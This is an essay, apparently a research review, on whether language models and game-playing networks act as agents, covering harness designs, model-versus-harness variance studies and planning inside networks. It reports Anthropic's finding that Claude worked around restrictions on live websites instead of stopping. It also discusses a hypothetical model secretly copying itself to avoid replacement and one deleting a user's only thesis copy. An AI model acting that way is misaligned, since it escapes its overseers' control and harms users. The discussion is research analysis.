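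Part of their evidence on representation comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Memorisation can't easily explain the model's play. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with one of them from the training data, the model played just as well in games that began with that move.

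But a system can represent a board without wanting to win the game. Goldstein and Levinstein first look for evidence about wants in experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024) with the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous proposals after playing as the responder. ChatGPT-4 didn't change its proposals, but it accepted smaller shares as the responder after playing as the proposer. These results suggest some sensitivity to the other player's position, though the models are now old and the games are short.

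Coding agents provide stronger and more recent evidence. They break a large task into smaller ones, write code in several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. A natural explanation is that the system believes a certain file contains the bug and wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution: the user supplies the goals, many agents start each session without any memory of the last one, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies rather than one coherent set of desires. None of these seems to rule out minimal agency, since employees who follow instructions can still act, as can spiders with poor memories.

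They consider instability the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, which makes it harder to say that its behaviour serves a goal. One possible explanation is that each conversation creates a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Another is that the model has a single goal in every conversation, such as pleasing the user. The second explanation could fit any behaviour unless someone specifies in advance what would please the user.

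*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise test of intention and applies it to both reinforcement-learning agents and language models. Someone intends an outcome if they would have been just as willing to take a different action that was guaranteed to bring it about. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have started the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. But he would still have started it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

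This test could show whether the tool-using model deletes `notes.txt` in order to get rid of it. Suppose the model deletes the file in 80 out of 100 runs. The experimenter then adds to the prompt that another program will delete the file that night, and penalises each tool call so that an unnecessary deletion is wasteful. If the model now deletes the file in only 5 runs, it was probably doing so to get rid of the file. If it still deletes the file in 80, the deletion had either some other purpose or none. Repeating the experiment with twenty different wordings would show whether the pattern is stable, which is the evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein ask for.

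Inferring intention from behaviour can go wrong when the agent makes mistakes. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural definition of intention agrees with one based on the agent's own beliefs and goals if the agent makes the best choice in every variation of the situation. But a language model may overlook the sentence about the other program and delete the file as before. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the model hadn't intended to get rid of it.

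### Whether a pattern is enough

If the tool-using model passed all of these tests, assuming that it has goals would improve our predictions, and the model would change its behaviour whenever its tools had different effects. Whether that would make it an agent depends on what goals are. For Dennett, to have a goal is just to behave in a way that the intentional stance reliably predicts. On his view, the tests would show that the model is an agent, and it would not matter that a parser carries out its tool calls.

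Several of the researchers who designed these tests do not claim that they capture all of agency. Jørgensen and colleagues say that rational, goal-driven behaviour is a useful starting point but not all there is to agency. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition from *Discovering Agents* but uses the term "functional agency", to separate it from anything that involves experience. Dung accepts Dennett's view of minimal goals but thinks that agency includes much more.

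Behaviour alone may not be enough to identify an agent. The triangle's path across the grid to the magenta balloon fitted a goal almost perfectly, but the goal may have been the experimenter's. A causal test can check this by moving the balloon. The triangle then changes course only if the experimenter steers it differently, so the agent must include the experimenter. The same test can show that a network and its code are not merely a puppet, because they adapt without anyone steering them.

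Tests of adaptation can't rule out every rival view of agency. A system could pass them all and still fail Barandiaran and colleagues' test of whether it keeps itself in existence, or Davidson's test of whether a belief and a desire caused the tool call in the right way. But anyone who accepts that a spider acts and denies that an adaptive artificial system does needs to name a further requirement. Requiring the system to execute its own outputs is a weak candidate, since tests of adaptation give the same result whether a leg, a line of code or a human assistant carries out the outputs.

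## Source-code studies and experiments on how much the surrounding code decides

The objection to network agency relies partly on the premise that fixed code selects among a network's outputs. Researchers have studied how far this holds for tool-using language models by reading the programs that surround them and by running the same model inside different programs.

### How engineers define an agent

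Many engineers define an agent with the equation "agent = model + harness". Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, credit its popularity to articles that Vivek Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain early that year. Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, adopt the equation and add that "A raw model is not an agent." Their definition of the harness includes even the prompts and settings such as the temperature.

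The equation rules out the network as an agent by definition, so it can't be evidence that the network doesn't act. It lists what engineers have to build, but doesn't show which part determines what the system does next.

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Anthropic's definition is narrower and distinguishes agents, in which the model directs the path, from workflows, in which a programmer codes the path in advance. Both kinds of system contain a model and a harness, so both satisfy the equation.

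A program that tidies a folder could be either. Here it is as a workflow:

```
for file in folder:
    answer = model("Keep, archive or delete?", file.text)
    if answer == "archive": archive(file)
    if answer == "delete":  delete(file)
```

This program goes through the files once, in order, whatever the model answers. The model's answer still determines what happens to each file, much as the classifier's score determines whether the cat flap opens. A tool-using model given the same request might list the folder, open two files with similar names, compare them, delete one and stop, a sequence that isn't written anywhere in its harness.

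### Giving control back to the program

Some engineers think that agents leave too much to the model. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *LLM-as-Code* that the program should control all looping, branching and ordering, and call the model only for steps that need reasoning or writing. In their example, a system has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A `for` loop visits all eight, but a model in charge of the loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early.

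Their main argument is that a model samples each decision about what to do next from a probability distribution, so errors accumulate. Suppose that each decision is right 99% of the time and that nothing corrects a mistake. The probability that 100 decisions in a row are all right is then

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A better model raises the 0.99, but never to 1. The calculation overestimates failure for a system that can detect a missing page and go back for it, but a `for` loop doesn't need that ability.

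Qi and colleagues report that their agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, in 15 steps. A public leaderboard lists the same model at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The leaderboard result comes from a different system, so the gap may have causes other than control flow. Fixed paths have also done well in software repair. Barbaste and colleagues cite Agentless, which always locates a fault, repairs it and validates the repair, in that order, and whose results were competitive with those of agent loops on one set of bugs.

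But the proposal still lets the model help decide which steps run. The program can prompt the model to choose the next stage and branch on its answer. An open-ended search can run as a loop in which the program limits the number of steps and the model chooses each one. Qi and colleagues also concede that control by the model may suit exploratory tasks with no known structure.

So how much the model determines is partly a design choice. This is awkward for anyone who takes Anthropic's distinction between agents and workflows as an account of agency, because an engineer could turn an agent into a workflow, or back, by rewriting the harness without changing the model's weights.

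### Claude Code and the 1.6%

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, analysed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. A simple while-loop at its centre calls the model, runs the tools the model names and repeats. Most of the code surrounds this loop, including a permission system with seven modes, five ways of shortening the model's input, storage for past sessions and code for delegating work to further agents.

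In their running example, a user asks the system to fix a failing test. The harness assembles the input and calls the model, which might ask to read the test file. The harness checks this request against its rules. A rule that denies a request overrides one that refers it to the user, which overrides one that allows it. If no rule matches the request, the user decides. Once a request passes, the harness runs the tool.

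This procedure contains no instructions for fixing a test. Liu and colleagues contrast Claude Code with Devin, a coding agent whose harness maintains explicit plans, and with LangGraph, a framework in which developers define a graph of permitted steps. Claude Code's designers left planning to the model and focused on the conditions in which the model works.

Liu and colleagues also repeat an estimate that only about 1.6% of the code is "AI decision logic" and the other 98.4% is operational infrastructure. They attribute the estimate to community analysis of the source code but don't say who did the analysis or how they sorted the lines, so readers can't check the figure.

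Even an accurate figure would not show how much the model decides. The small share of lines about decisions is not evidence that the model decides almost nothing, or that programmers left almost everything to it. The network's weights are not lines in this codebase, so even the 1.6% is code outside the model. If Anthropic connected the same program to a far weaker model, the percentage would stay the same, but the system's behaviour would change greatly.

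Lines of code also differ greatly in their effects. The game player's `argmax` line affects every move, but a programmer could add thousands of lines that draw the game on the screen without changing how it is played. Other lines matter only occasionally. Claude Code's permission system can stop a tool call, but Anthropic found that users approve 93% of the requests it refers to them, so asking for permission usually delays the call without changing it. When the system does block a call, the model's next output still determines what it tries instead.

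A harness can contain learned parts as well as hand-written code, so the division between model and harness doesn't match the division between learned and hand-written parts. For example, one mode of Claude Code's permission system, which belongs to the harness, uses a classifier that learned in training how to separate safe requests from dangerous ones.

### Eleven coding agents

In a study dated July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven coding agents, about four million lines. They found the same seven subsystems in every agent: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety controls, coordination with other agents, and ways for users to add features. Some agents reduce a subsystem to almost nothing.

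The smallest of the eleven, mini-SWE-agent, has roughly 100 lines of code, with one loop, one tool (a command line), a growing list of messages and limits on cost and steps. Its reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times larger. Developers reported these results themselves, with different models and at different times, so they can't show which harness is best. But they show that a model can do a lot with very little code around it. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the larger systems mainly add safety, error recovery, cost control and support for extensions.

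Hand-written code may also become less common. Seong and colleagues describe a procedure in which one agent attempts a task, a second diagnoses its failures and a third rewrites the first agent's harness, including its tools and loop. They had not yet reported results. If the procedure works, the fixed code around a model could contain decisions that another model made when it wrote the code.

### Crossing models with harnesses

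An experiment can measure what a line count can't. Researchers run each of several models inside each of several harnesses, and then calculate how much of the variation in scores goes with the model and how much with the harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write each average score as a sum:

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

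Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$ lies above or below that average, $\beta_h$ is the same measure for harness $h$, and $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the variation between repeated runs $\sigma$. The interaction, $\gamma_{mh}$, is the effect specific to the combination of model $m$ and harness $h$.

Suppose that two models get these scores:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
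|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 30 | 40 |

The overall average is 50. The models' averages are 15 points above and below it, and the harnesses' averages are 5 points above and below. Variance is calculated from the squares of these distances, so the shares are in the ratio 225 to 25, which gives the model 90% and the harness 10%. If Model B instead scored 40 in Harness 1 and 30 in Harness 2, both harnesses would average 50, the harness's own share would drop to zero, and the 10% would become interaction. Changing the harness would still change each model's score by 10 points, but in opposite directions.

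Wang and colleagues tested five openly available models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The 107 tasks involved calculating clinical scores, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data and using hospital websites. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for another 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On the patient-history tasks, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%.

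The harness often mattered because it determined whether the system answered at all. Wang and colleagues checked this across ten combinations of model and task type, covering the calculations and the patient histories. In eight of the ten, the harnesses' average scores on questions they all answered differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proportion of questions answered differed by as much as 0.54. With one model, a harness called ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations.

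They also built their own harness and switched off one mechanism at a time. Without the summaries that shorten a long history, one model overflowed its input limit in 67 of 72 attempts at the website tasks, and its score fell from 0.44 to 0.05. In another test, models had to find tools through a search function and were then supposed to call them through a special command. In 95 of 96 attempts at the calculations, the same model kept calling tools directly by name, and the harness rejected those calls. The model reached the same score as before but used three times as many tokens.

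In these cases, the harness affects how much of a task the model completes, but it doesn't determine which actions the model attempts. For example, a harness that ends a run early has a large effect on the score without determining which patient record the model tries to open.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller share for the harness. They ran three models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks, with one counted attempt per combination. The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the interaction for 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% was unexplained.

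The harness had more effect on token use. A model called Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. But some habits changed little between harnesses. A model called Inkling spent between 42% and 51% of its time reading and searching in all three.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference between 12% and 0.29% comes from how the figures were calculated. Wang and colleagues averaged each score over many tasks before dividing up the variance, which removed the differences between easy and hard tasks. Dan and colleagues divided up the variance among single results, each a pass or a failure.

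Suppose one model solves 95% of tasks and another solves 90%. The variance across all their individual results is 0.925 × 0.075, or about 0.069. The difference between the models contributes only 0.025² = 0.000625, or 0.9% of the total. If we first average each model's results over all the tasks, only two numbers remain, and the five-point difference between the models accounts for all the variance.

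We can make the studies more comparable by leaving out tasks and unexplained variation:

| Source of variation | MedicalHarness, as reported | SWE-Bench Pro V2, as reported | MedicalHarness, model and harness terms only | SWE-Bench Pro V2, model and harness terms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Averaged out | 31.7% | | |
| Model | 58% | 2.65% | 71% | 80% |
| Harness | 12% | 0.29% | 15% | 9% |
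| Interaction | 12% | 0.36% | 15% | 11% |
| Repeated runs or unexplained | 18% | 65.0% | | |

On this basis, the harness and the interaction make up roughly 29% in one study and 20% in the other, which are much closer than the studies' headline figures. Dan and colleagues also had less variation to find, because eight of their nine combinations of model and harness solved at least 89% of the tasks.

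Other comparisons have shown much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs the same models in several harnesses. On a set of software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in one harness and 34% in another. The set has only 50 tasks, so the difference is 17 tasks, but that is still a large effect.

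It is consistent with a modest average share, because an average can include a few very large gaps. In MedicalHarness itself, one model scored 0.36 on the patient histories in ZeroClaw and 0.80 in Claude Code.

The choice of models matters just as much. In their own experiment with three models and three harnesses, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. They had selected models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, but their harnesses ranged from a minimal one that didn't retry failed calls to one that checked every step and could return to an earlier state. Testing similar models with very different harnesses will make the harness account for a large share of the variance.

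Suppose we replace Model B in the imaginary scores with a Model C that scores 58 and 68. The models then lie only 1 point either side of the average, while the harnesses still lie 5 points either side. The harness's share rises from 10% to 96%, although switching harness still changes each model's score by 10 points.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered hypotheses and methods before collecting data, then tested five models in three harnesses. GAIA is a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. One harness had the model alternate between reasoning and tool use, one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one had the model write a complete plan before carrying it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the first harness and 84% in the second.

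That gap excludes attempts affected by an error at the model's provider, and it is 14 points if those attempts count as failures. The first harness also had different tools from the other two, so the gap can't be due to the structure of the loop alone. On the harder questions, the most capable of the three Claude models depended on the harness at least as much as the others did, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend on it less. We therefore can't assume that better models will make the harness unimportant.

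Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed 22 sets of tasks to see which rankings would hold up under new conditions. On the nine sets they examined most closely, rankings of complete systems (one model in one harness) had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, where 1 is perfect. For rankings of the models alone, reliabilities ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. They also found that a different harness can change which tasks a model solves without changing its total score, so comparing only totals can miss part of the harness's effect.

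### What a share of variance leaves out

None of these percentages measures how much of an action belongs to the model, because a share of variance depends on what differs between the cases. If ten swimmers race in the same pool, the water accounts for none of the difference in their times, although nobody could swim without it.

Every harness in these experiments carries out tool calls, so execution is nearly constant and contributes almost nothing to the variance, even though no task would succeed without it. The harness could therefore account for little of the variance even if execution is important, and for much of it without acting.

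These experiments measure contributions to results, and contributing to a result is also different from agency. Reading glasses can greatly improve someone's score on an eye test, but the glasses don't read the letters. Similarly, a harness that summarises a long history may raise a score by 39 points without being what pursues the task. To draw conclusions about agency from these experiments, we would still need an account of what acting requires.

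### Moving the decisions

A more informative experiment keeps the task the same and moves particular decisions from the code to the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, using a task in which a system has to collect trade records from a source that sometimes returns errors, repeats records or mixes in rows of totals. To succeed, the system must fetch every page, retry after errors, remove the duplicates and totals, and submit the rest.

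In the original harness, hand-written code did all of this. On the published leaderboard, two leading models both scored 97.5, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran seven models in this harness on one of the tasks, all seven submitted byte-for-byte identical data.

They then left these decisions to the model and scored each submission against the correct records. Eight models' average scores across five tasks ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for the two weakest. One of those two had collected records in other tests but submitted an empty result here, so not every zero reflects a bad decision about the data.

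GPT-4o often began by asking for page 0, which was the wrong number. In 30 runs of one task, it succeeded in all 14 runs in which it tried a different number and failed in the other 16. Random sampling may explain part of the difference between these runs, but the loop can't, because it was the same every time.

The premise that fixed code selects among the network's outputs describes the original version of this harness almost completely, because replacing the model changed nothing. In the other version, code still executes every call, but the model's outputs determine which pages the system requests, what it discards and when it submits. Whether the premise is true therefore has to be checked for each decision in each system, rather than settled for language-model agents in general.

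Zhang, Motaali and colleagues similarly say that a score on a test of ability shows that a model can make certain decisions only if the harness leaves those decisions to the model. Leaving them to the model isn't enough, though. In an intermediate version, the model decided only whether to retry or skip after an error. It never chose to skip in 120 runs, so these runs couldn't show what difference the choice made.

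### A bare model's answers

Researchers often study a model's tendencies without a harness, by describing a situation and asking the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are unlikely to represent what the same model does inside a harness. In one of their examples, researchers tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow, that it has access to the company's files and that it could secretly copy itself, and then ask whether it would.

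Inside a harness, the model would instead receive many chat messages, emails and documents, with the replacement mentioned once in passing. It would have to notice that the message was about itself, think of copying without being offered it as a yes-or-no choice, and then produce a series of working commands and respond to their results. A model could sincerely answer "no" to the questionnaire and still copy itself during a long task, or answer "yes" and never notice the opportunity.

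These differences are good reasons for doubt, but they don't show how often answers fail to match behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question empirically open. Starace also cites contrary evidence from a large study of six leading models by Gringras, which found that harnesses had little effect on measured safety when the test format stayed the same.

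An experimenter could test this with the folder-tidying system. They would first ask the bare model whether it would delete the only copy of a thesis, then give the same model the tools and a folder where an old email identifies `notes.txt` as that copy. If the model answers "no" a hundred times but deletes the file in thirty of a hundred runs, its answers poorly predict what the complete system does. The experimenter would still need to find out whether the model read the email and deleted the file anyway, or never opened the email.

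A model's description of what it would do is therefore weak evidence of what the whole system is disposed to do. This supports Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that dispositions to act belong primarily to the system that engineers build around the model.

### Actions that nobody wrote into the loop

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and use by the company's own staff. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

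The harness made these actions possible by connecting the model to the internet and running its tool calls. But a loop that calls the model, runs the tool it names and repeats contains no plan for getting around a restriction. The same loop would also have carried out an output that reported the problem and ended the task, so the model's outputs determined which course was taken.

Anthropic responded by changing what the system could reach. That was a sensible way to prevent further incidents, but it doesn't show that the connection itself acted. The incidents also don't show that the model intended anything. "Unintended" means that the people involved didn't want what happened, and a system can depart from their wishes without having any of its own.

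## What networks do when planning code is removed

The objection to network agency depends on the assumption that a network only evaluates and that code decides. Game-playing programs are a good test of this because many combine a network with hand-written search code that works through possible moves. Researchers can delete the search code and see how well the program plays without it. They can also look inside the network for anything that resembles a plan.

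### Go and chess without search

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) announced in October of that year, learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, together with an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. The search code starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest

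$$Q + U, \qquad U \propto \frac{P}{1+N}$$

where $Q$ is how well the move has turned out so far in the search, $P$ is the network's probability for it, and $N$ is how often the search has already tried it. When this leads to a new position, the code runs the network there and updates $Q$ for every move on the way. After many such trials (1,600 per move during training), the program favours the move that the search tried most often.

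In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The full program, which used search to plan its moves, reached 5,185. The raw network, with code that played its most probable move, reached 3,055. If the Elo formula holds over a gap this wide, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But it was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that used search and beat the European champion in 2015.

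The search code contributed a great deal, but the network still played very well without it. Training had also adjusted the network's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and deleting the search code afterwards doesn't undo those adjustments.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network from the start to play without search. They used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million games. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. The resulting program reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of them started from a board in the training data, so memorisation can't explain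 the result.

The table gives ratings from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs. These ratings are not comparable with the Go ratings or with ratings from games against people.

| Program | Plays the network's most probable move | Plays the move the network values most | Uses search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
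| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | | 2,299 | |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | | | 2,711 |

Even the program without search contains some hand-written code, which lists the legal moves, runs the network once for each, converts each output into an expected chance of winning, and plays the move with the highest chance. The program also needs a workaround for the rule that a position occurring three times is a draw, because the network receives little more than the current board.

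Evaluating every legal move resembles a search one move deep. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) measured how much this adds. Their largest network reached a rating of 2,385 when code used it to evaluate every legal move, and 2,347 when the network ran once and code played its most probable move. The network therefore kept most of its strength when the code did little more than select the top move from a single run.

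A network can play chess well without planning. It might have learned a vast number of rules of thumb, such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight, and represent nothing about later moves. Researchers have to examine what happens inside the network to tell whether it is planning or using rules of thumb.

### A route for each box

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network for such games, meaning one that carries an internal state from each step to the next. It learned from reward, without being given search code or a model of the game. It still behaved as if it planned. For example, it played better when it had extra computing time before moving.

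In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of this kind. The network played on a grid of 64 squares with four boxes and four targets. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for each square. They trained simple probes to predict from these numbers whether a box would later leave the square and, if so, which way the next one would go. The probes did far better than similar probes that received only the board.

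The predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when one turned out to be blocked, another replaced it. The experimenters also made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. After this, the routes better predicted what the network went on to do.

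A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos requires no planning.

Bush and colleagues therefore changed the network's state and observed what happened. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. Each probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible prediction $k$, such as "left" or "never". Adding this list to the network's numbers for a square,

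$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

pushes the stored numbers towards that prediction. The experimenters added "never" to squares on the short route and a direction to the start of the long one. They didn't change the board, the network's weights or the code that carried out the moves.

When the plan was changed in the network's last layer, the player solved the level by walking the long way in 98.8% of cases. In levels where the choice was how to push a box, the player pushed it the long way in 80.6% of cases. Random changes of similar size produced these detours in only 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, so the change to the plan caused the detours, rather than disturbance to the network in general. The evidence was weaker in the first layer, where the player pushed the box the long way in 56.2% of cases, against 31.5% with random changes.

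Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of how a Sokoban-playing network plans. Some of its connections encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned model of the game. When a planned route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so a different route can form.

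Butlin allows that searching ahead with a model may count as acting for reasons, but in one of Butlin's examples hand-written code did the searching. In the Sokoban network, the weights do the searching, an ability acquired through training with reward. The claim that networks only evaluate is therefore false of this network, unless "evaluate" covers forming a route, abandoning it and finding another, in which case evaluating includes much of what people ordinarily call deciding.

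Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well because both the game and the network's state are laid out as a grid. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a second type of network. They say it is still an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

### A rook that hasn't moved yet

Leela Chess Zero's network runs once per position, through 15 layers, and carries no internal state forward. Code then excludes the illegal moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether this single run takes later moves into account. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network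 relies on look-ahead, its information about h4 should affect its choice of the first move, even though no piece moves to h4 until White's second.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on an almost identical board where a small change, such as an extra piece, altered the best move. They then copied the numbers for one square in one layer from the second run into the first and measured how far the correct move's probability fell.

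In layer 10, copying the numbers for the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the numbers for the most influential unrelated square lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

One of the network's 360 attention heads often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the one number, out of about 1.5 million, that governed this link. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe could also identify the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights.

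These puzzles are unusually hard, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

But the network's output doesn't always follow its look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move, often a sacrifice, but the final output favoured another, usually a quieter one. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues counteracted the later layers' bias towards safe play, the network chose the winning move in 71.7%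 of them.

The same network also estimates who will win. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move it had favoured. So the move that code reads from the network is not simply the one the network rates highest. The weights produced this difference between evaluation and choice without any hand-written rule.

Leela has a weaker claim to agency than the Sokoban network because of how it was trained. Jenner and colleagues note that this version learned by supervised learning from an earlier model's search results. On Butlin's view, it therefore looks ahead but doesn't act, like the network that copies a game player. People who think looking ahead matters more than how a system learned to do it will find this conclusion hard to accept.

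### Choosing a rhyme

A language model produces one token at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic investigated whether one such model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, prepares for words it will write much later. In the main example, described in *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the model continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A component of the model's internal activity that represented "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line.

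When the researchers suppressed the component for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The most telling change is in the middle of the line, where "like a starving", which leads up to an animal, disappeared along with the rabbit. The researchers could also insert a component for "green" and make the model end a line with that word, even where it didn't rhyme.

Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. Three studies from 2026 tested open models and got mixed results.

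Hanna and Ameisen count something as a plan only if it causes a particular later word and shapes the words that lead up to it. The Qwen-3 models they tested can plan in this sense over short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right next word is "an" because the word after that will be "accountant". The largest model whose internals they studied, with 14 billion parameters, usually got this right. Switching off the components that represent the planned word made it worse at producing "an". Amplifying those components in cases where a model had failed greatly improved its performance.

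Rhymes were harder for the models, which had information about what sound to end on but mostly didn't prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen got the larger models to use a different rhyme about 40% of the time by changing the components for the rhyme at the end of the first line. But the rewritten lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and found that changing a model's internal state at a single token affected both the rhyme and the words before it. After one such change, a model's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and occurs even in the smallest models.

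A third study, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), helps to explain the disagreement. It replaced models' internal states with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it. In the larger models, the rhyme could be read from the states at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. Replacing those states in Gemma produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. In all the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, replacing the states at the line break had almost no effect, while replacing those at the last word had a large one.

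A model that looks back at "fright" whenever it needs a rhyme depends on that word but hasn't necessarily planned anything. Maar and colleagues used whichever position and layer gave the strongest effect, so some of their results may come from models looking back in this way. They also found that earlier words in the line change, which suggests that the models do more than look up the rhyme when they reach the end. For now, the Anthropic result remains the clearest example of a model planning a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with model size, so weak results from small models are poor evidence about the largest ones.

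Planning a rhyme wouldn't make a model an agent, on Butlin's view, if it planned only to predict text better. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary text prediction may do little to train a model to plan. During that training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the model has to continue from the mistaken "a".

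### Retrying, switching and stopping

The same kind of training can replace some of the rules in a harness. Suppose a programmer writes this rule for errors:

```
result = run(call)
tries = 1
while result.error and tries < 3:
    result = run(call)           # the same call again
    tries = tries + 1
```

Retrying a failed step works if a website was briefly unavailable, but not if a file doesn't exist. The programmer could add separate rules for missing files, expired passwords and other errors. Alternatively, the harness can pass every error to the model, and engineers can reward the model when it finishes the task.

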